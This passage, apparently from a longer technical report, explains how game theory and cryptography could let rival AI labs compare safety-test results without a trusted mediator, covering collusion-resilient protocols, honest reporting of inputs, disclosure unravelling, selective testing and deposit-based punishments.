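The protocols described so far deal with a lab that deviates on its own. But labs can also collude, intruders can take one over, and a mediator can do more than hand out an answer. Game theorists and cryptographers have worked out how large a group must be for its members to replace any mediator just by talking to each other.

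### Replacing a mediator who gives advice

Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000), in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, studied a mediator who privately advises two players what to do. Suppose labs A and B each have a new model and must choose whether to delay it for more testing or release it now. With the payoffs that Dodis and colleagues used (lab A's first), the game is

| | Lab B delays | Lab B releases |
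|---|---|---|
| Lab A delays | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Lab A releases | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for one lab to release and the other to delay. It is also an equilibrium for each lab to toss its own coin, which earns each 2.5 on average. If they toss one coin in public to decide who releases, each averages 3. A mediator can raise the average to 10/3 by picking at random among the three outcomes other than a double release and telling each lab only its own move. Neither lab gains by disobeying, since a lab told to delay expects 2.5 either way and a lab told to release gets 5 if it obeys. In Katz's similar game, a public coin would do as well as the mediator, but here private advice beats every public lottery over Nash equilibria that treats the labs equally.

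Cheap talk means non-binding messages among the players, without a mediator. Imre Bárány had proved that two players with unlimited computing power cannot use it to achieve more than such public lotteries do. Dodis and colleagues proved that players with realistic computing power can match any payoffs a mediator's advice could give them, provided that secure two-party computation is possible. In this game, the labs would start from a public list of the three permitted pairs of moves.

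1. Lab A shuffles the list, encrypts each move separately and sends the result to lab B.
2. Lab B picks one encrypted pair at random. It re-encrypts lab A's move so that lab A can't recognise it, adds a random number to its own move under the encryption, and sends both back.
3. Lab A decrypts both. It can read its own move, but lab B's is masked by the random number. It returns the masked value to lab B.
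4. Lab B subtracts its random number and reads its move.

This is safe if both labs follow the instructions. To stop them from cheating, Dodis and colleagues added zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement about hidden data without revealing anything else about the data. Their streamlined version needs only five messages.

Lab A learns its move first and could quit during step 3, before it returns the masked value. Lab B would respond by releasing, and lab A could then get at most 1, which it would get by delaying. Lab A expects at least 2.5 from following any advice it receives, so it has no reason to quit. Early stopping, the problem behind Cleve's theorem, matters less here because both labs still have to act after the conversation ends, and each can punish the other for quitting. If the labs only want to learn a number, they have no later move they can use as punishment, unless there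 is one in their wider relationship.

### Colluding labs and compromised labs

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) extended the question to any number of players and to coalitions. In its model, each player has some private information, such as a failure count, and eventually takes an action, such as reporting the answer. Cheap talk implements a mediator if it leads to the same actions with the same probabilities as the mediator would, for every combination of private information.

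A Nash equilibrium need not survive collusion. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gives an example in which everyone picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each gets 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. Any other outcome pays nobody. No player gains by switching to 1 alone, but any pair gains by switching together. An equilibrium is $k$-resilient if no coalition of up to $k$ players can gain by deviating. In symbols, for every coalition $K$ of at most $k$ players, there is no joint deviation $\tau_K$ with

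$$u_i(\tau_K,\sigma_{-K}) > u_i(\sigma) \quad\text{for all } i \in K,$$

where $\sigma$ is the recommended strategy profile and $\sigma_{-K}$ is the part of it played by everyone outside the coalition. A stronger version requires that not even one member gain, which covers a ringleader who bribes or threatens the others. The group sizes below are the same for both versions.

Resilience does not protect the players who stay loyal. In Halpern's second example, everyone at a bargaining table gets 2 if all stay. If anyone leaves, the leavers get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition gains by leaving, but one erratic player who leaves anyway reduces the payoff of everyone who stays to 0. An equilibrium is $t$-immune if no group of up to $t$ players can make anyone else worse off, whatever it does. These players could be malicious, be compromised by intruders, or have preferences that the designer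 misjudged. For example, a lab that wants to publish everybody's results considers itself altruistic, but it violates the assumption that labs want exclusive knowledge.

A $(k,t)$-robust equilibrium is $t$-immune, and no coalition of up to $k$ self-interested players gains by deviating, even with help from $t$ others who may do anything. Nash equilibrium is the case $k=1$, $t=0$. When $k=1$, every lab may be self-interested, as long as no two coordinate.

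Some of the theorems need a punishment strategy, a response by the remaining players that leaves deviators worse off than if they had followed the protocol. An $m$-punishment strategy must work against any $m$ deviators. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2008) uses a game in which three players want to learn a secret bit. Each player gets 1 if all are right, 2 if it is right and another player is wrong, and −3 if it is wrong. The others punish a deviator by answering 0 without sharing anything. A deviator that must then guess does best by answering 1, which gives it 2 or −3 with equal probability. Its average is −0.5, compared with 1 for cooperating.

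Other theorems guarantee only an $\epsilon$-implementation, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount $\epsilon$ by deviating. Real cryptography requires some allowance of this kind, since a player can always try to guess a key. Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Equilibria*, point out that even a tiny chance of success can change the equilibrium if the prize is large enough. They propose comparing a player's average payoff over a limited number of plays with and without the deviation, so that gains too rare to show up do not count. By that standard, an equilibrium proved with unbreakable cryptography carries over to real cryptography. The result covers assumptions about the world, such as the difficulty of a mathematical problem, but not assumptions about behaviour, such as an honest majority, because the equilibrium is supposed to predict behaviour.

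### Five group sizes and their lower bounds

Abraham, Dolev and Halpern give the following conditions for replacing a mediator among $n$ players. They assume throughout that the game with the mediator already has a $(k,t)$-robust equilibrium and that messages arrive on time. "Cryptography" means standard hardness assumptions and players with limited computing power. A public-key infrastructure is a trusted registry of the keys players use to check each other's signatures.

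| Group size | What else the players need | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| $n > 3k+3t$ | Only private channels between each pair | An exact replacement with a fixed maximum length, whatever the players' utilities |
| $n > 2k+3t$ | A $(k+t)$-punishment strategy and known utilities | An exact replacement that is quick on average but has no maximum length |
| $n > 2k+2t$ | A broadcast channel | An $\epsilon$-implementation whose length does not depend on utilities or $\epsilon$ |
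| $n > k+3t$ | Cryptography and known utilities | An $\epsilon$-implementation that may take longer for greedier players |
| $n > k+t$ | Cryptography, a public-key infrastructure and known utilities | An $\epsilon$-implementation that may take longer for greedier players |

With the two cryptographic options, a smaller $\epsilon$ may also require a longer protocol unless the players have a punishment strategy.

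The $3k+3t$ bound comes from a problem called Byzantine agreement, in which parties must settle on one answer even though some may lie. Suppose lab C privately tells lab A "pass" and lab B "fail". Lab B then tells lab A that it heard "fail". Lab A cannot tell whether lab C gave them different answers or lab B is misreporting what lab C said. Without signatures, honest parties cannot be sure of agreeing if a third or more of the group may lie.

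Abraham, Dolev and Halpern turned this into games where a coalition gains by breaking the agreement. In one, a cooperating player gets 1 and a successful saboteur gets $2M$. If an attack on the protocol succeeds with probability $p$, the saboteur's expected payoff is more than $2Mp-1$, which exceeds 3 once $M>2/p$. However small $p$ is, some value of $M$ makes the attack worthwhile, so no single protocol is safe for all utilities. In another game, which has no punishment strategy, an attack succeeds at least one time in six and yields 16 when it does. The average payoff from attacking is more than 2.6, compared with 1 for cooperating, so even a slightly imperfect replacement for the mediator is impossible.

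A known maximum length is also a problem in groups of at most $3k+3t$. In the secret-bit game, there is a first round by which all three players are certain to have learned the bit. In that round, a player who will learn the bit from the others' messages anyway can send a misleading message. It loses nothing by doing so, and its payoff rises if another player then answers wrongly. Halpern and Teague had found that protocols with a known last round fail the demanding test of iterated deletion, and here a known last round rules out even an exact Nash equilibrium. Groce and Katz can use fixed lists because they disregard negligible gains.

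Punishment reduces the requirement to more than $2k+3t$ players because a self-interested player, unlike a malicious one, is afraid of getting caught. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern's proof that groups of $2k+3t$ or fewer are too small relies on the same distinction. With one player of each type, the minimum is six players.

Broadcast prevents a player from telling different people different things, but it doesn't help once $k+t$ players make up half of the group. The group can then split into two blocs that must hide secrets from each other, and without cryptography this is much like Bárány's two-player case. Cryptography removes this obstacle, but the protocol may have to run longer. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern proved that for groups of at most $2(k+t)$, no fixed average running time is enough for every game. The coin protocols likewise needed more attempts when the labs were greedier.

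Signatures let players prove who said what only if everyone agrees on whose key is whose. In groups larger than $k+3t$, the players can reach this agreement among themselves. In groups of $k+3t$ or fewer, malicious players can show different keys to different people, which brings back the original problem of agreement. The players then need a registry or a trusted preparatory phase in which everyone can broadcast.

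### What two, three and six labs would need

The conditions give these requirements for small groups of labs.

| Deviators to withstand | Two labs | Three labs | Six labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One self-interested lab ($k=1$, $t=0$) | Cryptography | Punishment, broadcast or cryptography | Nothing extra |
| Two colluding labs ($k=2$, $t=0$) | Not covered | Cryptography | Punishment, broadcast or cryptography |
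| One self-interested and one compromised lab ($k=1$, $t=1$) | Not covered | Cryptography and a key registry | Punishment, broadcast or cryptography |
| Two colluding labs and one compromised lab ($k=2$, $t=1$) | Not covered | Not covered | Cryptography |

Three labs are one too few to meet the easiest condition. If they don't want to rely on cryptography or a broadcast channel, they need a punishment strategy, fairly accurate knowledge of each other's utilities, and a protocol with no maximum length. A fourth lab would remove all three requirements, as long as no two labs collude. In practice labs would use cryptography anyway, because they need it to protect their communications. The main drawback would then be that the designer has to know roughly how tempted the labs are to cheat.

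The 2006 paper by Abraham and colleagues includes a secret-sharing protocol that withstands coalitions of up to $n-1$ players, so it can protect even one lab against all the others. Like Gordon and Katz's protocol, it hides the real secret among worthless ones. Suppose labs A and B pool their pieces and withhold them from lab C. They still need lab C's piece, which is useful only if the secret happens to be real in that round, and lab C stops cooperating after they cheat. Colluding therefore doesn't improve their odds, and the condition that deters a lone cheat also deters them, as long as the designer sets $U^+$ to the best payoff that any coalition member could get. Abraham and colleagues also had rival companies in mind, which would compute statistics from their combined private databases.

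For three labs with $k=t=1$, a punishment strategy is both unnecessary and impossible. It would have to let one loyal lab hurt two deviators at once, but in a 1-immune equilibrium no single lab can hurt the other two.

Immunity is also hard to satisfy for the questions the labs want to settle. A compromised lab can enter "fail" in the comparison question and change the joint answer from "every lab passed" to "not every lab passed". If this leaves the other labs worse off, the equilibrium is not 1-immune even with a perfect mediator, and the table's rows with $t=1$ do not apply. The labs could choose a function that names the lab that failed, but they would lose the secrecy that made them want a joint answer.

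The lower bounds can be too pessimistic. They show only that below each group size there is at least one game whose mediator the players can't replace. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern point out that the players can still manage without one in other games. Their counterexamples reward players heavily for causing disagreement or for being right when others are wrong. For a simple calculation, three labs could do without a punishment strategy if they all want an accurate answer and lose nothing when their rivals learn it. The table alone therefore doesn't show that a particular safety question is impossible to answer without a mediator.

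Abraham, Dolev and Halpern also consider the objection that three companies could simply hire an auditing firm. They reply that groups on the internet change constantly and may not have time to find a mediator they trust. This isn't very convincing for leading AI labs, which are few and can take months to negotiate a contract. More relevantly, they admit that the theorems still require trust in channels that nobody can intercept and, in small groups, in the key registry, but they expect that people may find these easier to trust than an intermediary. An auditor running the cross-test question would hold lab A's weights, while a registry holds only public keys. A dishonest registry could help an impostor pose as lab B, but three labs can guard against that by exchanging keys in person.

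### Threats that nobody would carry out

A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that the player making it would never carry out. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) gives the example of a player who demands a dollar and threatens to destroy the world otherwise. Paying is a Nash equilibrium because the threat is never tested. Dodis and colleagues acknowledged that their own punishment has the same weakness, since it might hurt the punisher too. Labs would face this problem if, for instance, they threatened to abandon a joint evaluation they all needed.

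The usual remedy in game theory is subgame perfection, which requires every player's strategy to be optimal from every point in the game onwards. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, found that this standard doesn't work with cryptography. For any particular encrypted message, there is some short program that happens to contain the right key, so no realistic strategy is optimal after every message. They defined a weaker one that rules out only empty threats. A threat is empty if a player could profit by ignoring it and counting on the other to respond sensibly. They found a two-player protocol that meets the weaker standard, but only for advice that amounts to a public lottery over Nash equilibria. In the release game, the labs could therefore get 3 each but not 10/3.

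Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen (2013) showed in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that two players can replace the mediator without empty threats if and only if every piece of advice leaves its recipient expecting at least as much as in the recipient's worst Nash equilibrium. The release game meets this condition because lab A gets 1 in its worst Nash equilibrium, where it delays and lab B releases, but expects 2.5 after the worst advice. Lab B's threat to release is credible because lab B would get 5 by carrying it out.

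Hubáček and colleagues also constructed infinitely many games, each with a single Nash equilibrium, for which removing the mediator fails. The mediator's plan is better for both players on average, but a player who receives one particular piece of advice expects a lower payoff than the equilibrium would give. That player would rather quit, and the other can't credibly threaten anything worse than the equilibrium the quitter wants. Labs could face the same situation if a joint plan sometimes required one of them to make a large sacrifice.

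Even a credible threat may fail to deter cheating if the labs can renegotiate. In the coin protocols, everyone stops for good after a missing message. This threat is credible in the narrow sense that no lab gains by sending its piece if it expects the others to stay silent. But if all the labs still want the answer, they would be better off agreeing to start again, and a lab that expects this has less to fear from cheating.

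Larger groups can avoid this problem by not relying on punishment. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* proves that groups of more than $3k$ players can replace a mediator in sequential equilibrium, which requires players to respond optimally to their beliefs even in situations that should never arise. For $k=1$, four players are enough, whereas the best earlier result needed five. The proof gives coalitions "paranoid" beliefs. A coalition that receives strange messages concludes that the others misbehaved only towards it and are still honest with each other. It expects the rest of the group to carry on correctly whatever it does, so it has no reason to deviate. For four labs that don't collude, requiring credible behaviour therefore adds no further conditions, but three labs are too few for the theorem.

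### When messages can arrive late

All the group sizes so far are for labs that share a clock. On an ordinary network, a lab whose messages are delayed looks the same as one that is deliberately silent. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) gives the larger group size needed when messages may take arbitrarily long but eventually arrive.

| Type of replacement | With a shared clock | Without one |
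|---|---|---|
| Exact, without punishment | $n > 3k+3t$ | $n > 4k+4t$ |
| Approximate, without punishment | $n > 3k+3t$ | $n > 3k+3t$ |
| Exact, with punishment | $n > 2k+3t$ | $n > 3k+4t$ |
| Approximate, with punishment | $n > 2k+3t$ | $n > 2k+3t$ |

These conditions don't assume cryptography or broadcast. The punishment results rely on something like a will, in which each player leaves instructions to punish the others if that player is still waiting for a message when everything else has stopped. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) proved that the bound of $4k+4t$ is tight. Four labs could replace a mediator exactly if they had a shared clock. Without one, they would need a fifth lab, and three labs could manage only an approximate replacement, with punishment.

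A more serious problem for safety evaluations is that an asynchronous protocol can leave out honest labs. Geffner and Halpern explain that a computation that withstands $t$ silent parties must be able to finish without $t$ of the inputs, and an adversary who controls the delays can choose which inputs are left out. If six labs ask the comparison question, the answer might therefore cover only five of them, and the missing lab could be the one that failed. Generous deadlines are safer, since the labs don't need a result within seconds. If every lab has a week to send each message, the network is close enough to having a shared clock, although a protocol with hundreds of rounds would then take years.

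### Coin tosses that nobody wants to rig

Labs might need a fair random choice, for instance to decide whose model to test first or which prompts to draw from a larger pool. Cleve proved that no protocol can guarantee an unbiased coin if half of the parties may cheat. Researchers have since studied a weaker requirement, that no coalition should want to bias the coin. This is easier to achieve because a protocol can make deviation favour an outcome that the coalition dislikes.

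Early protocols of this kind assumed that each party wanted exactly one outcome. Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences*, let each party assign its own value to each outcome. One of their protocols withstands coalitions with a majority of the parties, and another withstands coalitions with a majority of the total utility at stake. Measuring coalitions by utility may suit labs better if one lab has far more at stake in the draw than the others.

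Liu-Zhang, Masserova and colleagues (2026) proved in *Game Theory Does Not Always Help* that self-interest can't substitute for computational assumptions once half of the parties may collude, except in one special case with four parties. They also found that without a broadcast channel, even computational assumptions are not enough once a third may deviate, except in a special case with six parties. With three labs, a single deviator reaches that threshold. These results are compatible with the table for small groups, whose cryptographic entries allow a small gain $\epsilon$ and, without punishment, a running time that grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

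The parties' preferences may be secret. If a lab strongly prefers to keep certain prompts out of a test, that preference reveals where it expects its model to fail. Branco, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretically Fair Distributed Coin Tossing With Private Preferences*, designed protocols that hide each honest party's preferences and still ensure that a coalition loses by deviating. To prevent misreporting, these protocols rely on a certifying authority that authenticates every preference and publishes only aggregate statistics. Labs could then toss the coin without a mediator, but they would still need a trusted party to certify their preferences.

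## Whether a lab would enter its true results

None of the protocols so far prevents input substitution, where a lab follows the protocol correctly but enters a false result. Zero-knowledge proofs can make parties follow a protocol, but they show only that each message is consistent with the input the party chose.

Some inputs can't be false. Halpern and Teague give the example of an election, in which whatever a voter enters is by definition that person's vote. Senators who tell a colleague how they intend to vote on a bill, however, may then vote differently. The bids in the Danish sugar-beet auction were like votes in an election, since a bid is whatever the farmer offers. A lab's failure count can be false, as the senators' replies can, because it describes something that happened outside the computation.

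### Which questions self-interested parties answer honestly

Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Non-cooperative computation*, asked which functions self-interested parties would compute honestly if they had a perfect mediator. Each party declares an input, and the mediator applies the function to the declared inputs and announces the result to everyone. A party's strategy covers both what it declares and what it concludes from the announcement and its own true input. The strategy includes the conclusion because a party that lied about its input can correct for the lie when it interprets the announcement.

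Each party wants above all to know the right answer, which Shoham and Tennenholtz call correctness. It also wants the others to get the answer wrong, which they call exclusivity. They compare the parties to biologists who have each deciphered part of a genome. Each biologist wants the whole sequence in order to publish it, and would prefer to be the sole author. Correctness strictly outranks exclusivity, so a party won't accept any risk of getting the answer wrong itself in order to mislead the others.

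Shoham and Tennenholtz proved their main theorem for functions $w$ whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1, assuming that every combination of inputs is possible. Truth-telling is an equilibrium if and only if $w$ has neither of these properties:

- $w$ is reversible if, for some party, changing its input always changes the output. In symbols, $w(0,y) \neq w(1,y)$ for every combination $y$ of the others' inputs.
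- $w$ is dominated if some party has an input $v$ that settles the output by itself, although switching to the other input would sometimes change it. In symbols, $w(v,y)$ is the same for every $y$, but $w(1-v,y)$ is different for at least one $y$.

When the mediator computes an exclusive-or, a lab can lie about its input and still work out the true answer. Suppose lab A holds 1, lab B holds 1 and lab C holds 0, so the true answer is 0. If lab A enters 0 instead, the mediator announces 1. Lab A knows that its lie reversed the answer, so it concludes 0, while its rivals believe the answer is 1.

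The comparison question is dominated, because it is a logical AND of the labs' results and a single failure makes the answer "no". A lab that failed therefore knows the true answer already. If it enters "pass" and both rivals passed, the mediator wrongly tells them that every lab passed. If each rival passes independently with probability 90%, the lie misleads them 81% of the time, while the liar is never misled because it knows its own result. By lying, the failed lab also learns whether both rivals passed, which it would not learn from an honest report. A lab that passed has no such temptation, because if it entered "fail" it would always hear "no" and learn nothing.

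When a function has neither property, a lab that lies risks getting the wrong answer. The liar hears a single bit and can believe it, reverse it, always conclude "yes" or always conclude "no". Believing the bit is always right only if the liar's input never matters. Reversing it is always right only if the function is reversible, and a fixed conclusion is always right only if the liar's true input settles the answer. The majority function has none of these features. If lab A holds 1 but enters 0 and then hears 0, it can't tell whether its rivals both hold 0, which makes the announcement true, or are split, which makes it false.

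A longer conversation with the mediator doesn't help. In *Towards a General Theory of Non-Cooperative Computation*, McGrew, Porter and Shoham prove that if any protocol with the mediator leads every party to the right answer, so does one in which the parties just declare their true inputs and believe the announcement. Removing the mediator doesn't help either, though Halpern and Teague proved that three or more parties can replace it with standard cryptography for every function that meets Shoham and Tennenholtz's condition.

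### Changing the function, or paying for bad news

The labs could choose a different function. The same reasoning extends to failure counts.

| What three labs compute | How a lab can lie without risk | Is truth-telling an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Total failures | Enter a wrong count, then correct the total | No |
| Highest count | Enter 0, then take the larger of the announced count and its own | No |
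| Did every lab pass? | Enter "pass" after failing | No |
| Median count | It can't | Yes |
| Did most labs pass? | It can't | Yes |

The highest count is an especially bad choice because a lab can lie and still work out the true answer, whatever its own result. A lab with 5 failures that enters 0 is told the higher of its rivals' counts. If that is above 5, it is the true answer, and otherwise the true answer is 5. With the median, the same lie can leave the lab unsure of the true answer. It is told 3 whether its rivals have 3 and 4 failures or 3 and 9, but the true median is 4 in the first case and 5 in the second. Shoham and Tennenholtz state more generally that, with independent inputs, truth-telling is an equilibrium for every position in the ranking except the highest and the lowest.

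Unfortunately, a safety agreement is usually about the worst model. The median of three counts doesn't show how bad the worst one is, and "most labs passed" can be true even if one lab's model is very dangerous.

The positive results also depend heavily on the strict ranking. Suppose three labs ask the majority question and each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Being right alone is worth 10 to lab A, a shared right answer is worth 1, and being the only lab in the wrong is worth −10. Lab A holds 1, enters 0, and concludes 1 whatever it hears. Its rivals both hold 1 a quarter of the time, and then everyone is right. They are split half the time, and then only lab A is right. They both hold 0 a quarter of the time, and then only lab A is wrong. Its average payoff is

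$$\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 10+\tfrac14\cdot(-10)=2.75,$$

compared with 1 for honesty. Majority is therefore safe only for labs that care much more about the answer than about misleading their rivals.

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's version with money, the mediator could also pay a small sum to every lab that reports a failure. A lab that passed wouldn't lie to collect the money, because it would then lose the chance to learn the answer. With independent inputs, this works for every function that isn't reversible. If the labs' results are correlated, payments work for every function. The mediator gives each lab a bet on what the others will report, with odds that depend on the lab's own report and favour the lab only if that report is true.

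These payments can be tiny only because the theory treats misleading rivals as a tie-breaker between options a lab otherwise values equally. If a lab would lose a large contract by admitting a failure, the payment would have to be worth at least as much as the contract, and the labs would be rewarding each other for building unsafe models.

### What the answer says about a lab

McGrew and colleagues added two motives to correctness and exclusivity. Privacy is the wish to hide one's own input, and what they call voyeurism is the wish to learn the others' inputs. They analysed all 24 strict rankings of the four motives. If exclusivity outranks correctness, truth-telling isn't an equilibrium for any function. If correctness comes first, Shoham and Tennenholtz's condition is unchanged.

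If the labs put privacy above correctness, and both above exclusivity, the function must never let one lab deduce another's input. Majority with three labs breaks this rule, since a lab that failed and learns that most labs passed knows that both rivals did. With five labs, majority can avoid such certainty, but it still leaks some information. If the labs also object to partial leaks, every pair of inputs must be equally informative about the output. McGrew and colleagues found a function for seven parties that meets this condition and treats them all alike. It returns 1 if exactly 1, 2, 4 or 5 of the inputs are 0, and it is hard to think of a safety question with that form.

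All four motives concern who knows what. Halpern and Teague's payoffs for multiparty computation likewise depend only on the information each party ends up with. But a lab also cares what the answer implies about it. A "yes" to the comparison question may reassure customers and regulators, and a "no" may lead to an investigation. A lab with these concerns whose true result was "fail" would enter "pass" even if it had no interest in misleading its rivals.

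Changing the function doesn't deter that kind of lie. On the majority question, entering "pass" can only move the announcement towards "most labs passed". The liar may no longer know the true answer, but it may not mind much if it lied to get that announcement. But concern for reputation discourages some lies that the standard theory predicts. A lab with good results is unlikely to exaggerate its failures to confuse its rivals about the total. Outsiders could therefore believe a report of failure but should give little weight to an unverified report of success.

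### Two labs that can report, lie or abstain

Suppose labs A and B each have an independent 80% chance of having passed, and they use the computation to find out whether both did. Outsiders see only the answer. Each lab's payoff is ten times the probability that outsiders then assign to its having passed.

If outsiders expect honesty, "yes" is worth 10 to each lab. After "no", there is a 16% prior chance that only lab A passed, 16% that only lab B did and 4% that neither did. Outsiders therefore think that each lab passed with probability 16/36, which is worth 4.4. They treat abstaining as an admission of failure, worth 0. If lab B is honest, lab A's average payoffs are

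| What lab A does | Lab A passed | Lab A failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reports truthfully | 8.9 | 4.4 |
| Lies | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Abstains | 0 | 0 |

Every lab enters "pass", whether or not it passed. Outsiders can work this out, and once they expect it, they learn nothing from a "yes". They go back to their original estimate of 80%, and every lab gets 8. Failed labs gain from this, while labs that passed lose the chance to show that they did. In this example, failed labs won't report honestly as long as "yes" looks better than "no", because they risk nothing by entering "pass".

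Now suppose the labs can enter only true results. A lab that failed would rather report, for a payoff of 4.4, than abstain, for a payoff of 0, because the joint answer doesn't reveal which lab failed. But if lab B passed and hears "no", it can raise its payoff from 4.4 to 10 by publishing proof of its own result, which shows that lab A failed. Verifiable inputs therefore undermine some of the secrecy that made a joint answer attractive, unless the labs can bind themselves not to publish. The labs can still hide their exact counts, since a proof only has to show that a count was within the limit.

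### When silence gives a lab away

Economists call this process unravelling. The classic sources are Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*. In Milgrom's sales example, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product.

Suppose a lab's failure count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, and the lab can prove it at no cost. If outsiders assume that a silent lab has the average count of 5, every lab with fewer than 5 failures discloses. The remaining labs average 7.5, so those with 5, 6 or 7 failures now gain by disclosing. That leaves labs with 8, 9 or 10 failures, which average 9, so a lab with 8 discloses. A lab with 9 then discloses to avoid being grouped with labs that have 10. Only a lab with 10 failures has nothing to gain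 from disclosing, so outsiders can infer its count from its silence.

Unravelling depends on conditions that AI labs may not meet. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) lists several exceptions from earlier research, one of which is that proof may be costly. In the example above, if proof costs slightly more than the reputation a lab loses for one failure, the labs with 8, 9 and 10 failures stay silent.

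Outsiders may also be unsure whether a silent lab could have proved anything. Suppose 80% of labs would pass, but 30% of all labs cannot prove their results. The silent labs are then the 30% that can't prove anything and the 14% that can but failed. About 55% of these silent labs (24/44) would pass. Silence is therefore worth 5.5 on the earlier scale, so a failed lab prefers it to exposure. While verification remains rare, labs with bad results can claim they couldn't take part.

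Outsiders must also draw the right conclusion when a lab reports nothing. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) tested theories of communication in laboratory experiments with verifiable and unverifiable messages. In theory, a sender's ability to commit to a way of reporting affects how much information gets through, and the effect is opposite for the two kinds of message. Participants responded to commitment broadly as predicted, but some did not behave as the theory required. Specialists at rival labs may be quicker than the public to treat a missing result as a bad one.

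### Disclosing only on agreed terms

A lab may stay silent even with good results if proving them would reveal something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries on the brink of war. Country 2 may be militarily strong or weak, and it has a vulnerable point whose location is secret. Inspectors who verified its strength would also discover the vulnerable point.

Suppose a strong country 2 would win a war over some territory with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3. War costs each side 0.1, and the whole territory is worth 1. If country 1 thinks country 2 is strong with probability below 2/3, its best offer is 0.2, which only a weak country 2 would accept. A strong country 2 fights and expects $0.7-0.1=0.6$. If it let the inspectors in, country 1 would raise its offer to 0.6 but would also attack the weak point. Country 2 therefore keeps its secret, and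 the countries fight a war that leaves both worse off than a peaceful split of 0.7 for country 2 and 0.3 for country 1.

Conditional disclosure can prevent this war. Country 2 shares its information only if country 1 has committed to offering 0.7 and leaving the weak point alone. In the general model, every player submits a device that checks the others' devices before revealing anything. If every device matches the agreed plan, the players exchange information and carry it out. If one player's device doesn't match, the other players share information only among themselves and punish that player. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that this can sustain any achievable outcome in which every player expects at least as much as it could secure against such punishment.

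Like the inspectors' report, a lab's test records might prove that a model passed but also show rivals how the model works or which prompts come closest to breaking it. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention that sharing a neural network's parameters could expose exploitable information in this way. They also cite a model in which a firm stays silent to protect a secret technology.

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, a later version of the paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) suggest MPC as one way to build such devices, but acknowledge that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems have the transparency and ability to commit that the model requires. Labs may not need all of this. If country 2 could prove its strength without revealing its weak point, ordinary unravelling would be enough to prevent the war. Cryptography could similarly let labs prove that they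 passed without revealing anything else.

The model assumes that whatever a player discloses is true, so it addresses reluctance to share information, not input substitution. It also gives a failed lab no reason to take part if it would do better outside the agreement even after any punishment. Such a lab may not want to be able to prove its results at all. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies parties who don't gain from being fully known, such as an employee whose employer would use the information to drive a harder bargain. According to the paper, being able to disclose evidence can leave such a party worse off in some equilibria than having no evidence.

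### True results that still mislead

Verifiable inputs rule out false results, but a lab can still choose which true results to enter. Suppose lab A's model fails on average nine times per thousand prompts, and the limit is six. On a fresh random set of 1,000 prompts, it has about a 21% chance of staying within the limit by luck. If lab A privately runs ten such tests and enters the best result, its chance of passing rises to about 90%. That result is true, and a proof that the count is correct would not reveal the other nine tests.

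*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) models this kind of freedom, with a sender who privately chooses which experiments to run and which evidence to reveal. Publicly announcing one test helps only if outsiders know that the lab isn't running others. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, consider a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can then run more in private and report selectively. In every equilibrium, the sender does worse than if it could bind itself to its best public experiment alone, provided that outsiders are unsure enough about how many extra experiments it can run and that it could gain from reporting selectively after that best experiment. Labs could therefore benefit from giving up the freedom to run hidden tests, if they could prove that they had done so.

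Lab A has less opportunity to do this with the cross-test question, because it can't rehearse on prompts that lab B keeps secret, and lab B knows how many times the two labs have run the test together. Lab A can still rehearse on similar prompts and enter whichever version of its model does best.

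## What can punish a lab that quits or cheats

Some of the theorems on removing a mediator need a punishment strategy. In the games they study, the other players usually punish by withholding what they know or making a harmful move. AI companies could also take a cheating lab's money, publish proof of what it did, sue it, or shut it out of later exchanges. Whether any of this works depends mostly on whether the other labs notice the deviation.

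### Deposits that a quitter loses

*How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols* (Bentov and Kumaresan, 2014) uses money to deter parties from quitting early. Its building block is a conditional payment called claim-or-refund. The sender deposits a sum and names a secret value. The receiver gets the money if it publishes that value by a deadline, and otherwise the sender gets it back.

Suppose labs A, B and C have run an ordinary MPC protocol that splits the answer into three pieces, and they need all three to recover the answer. Each lab holds one piece and a list of commitments to all three, so anyone with the list can check whether a published piece is genuine. The labs agree that a lab denied the answer should receive $q$ in compensation.

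1. Labs A and B each deposit $q$, which lab C can claim by publishing all three pieces.
2. Lab C deposits $2q$, which lab B can claim by publishing lab A's piece and its own.
3. Lab B deposits another $q$, which lab A can claim by publishing its own piece.
4. The labs then claim in the reverse order. Lab A publishes its piece and collects $q$ from lab B. Lab B publishes two pieces and collects $2q$ from lab C. Lab C publishes all three and collects $q$ from each of the others.

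| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone finishes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lab C quits once it knows the answer | $+q$ | $+q$ | $-2q$ |
| Lab B stops after lab A has published | $+q$ | $-q$ | 0 |

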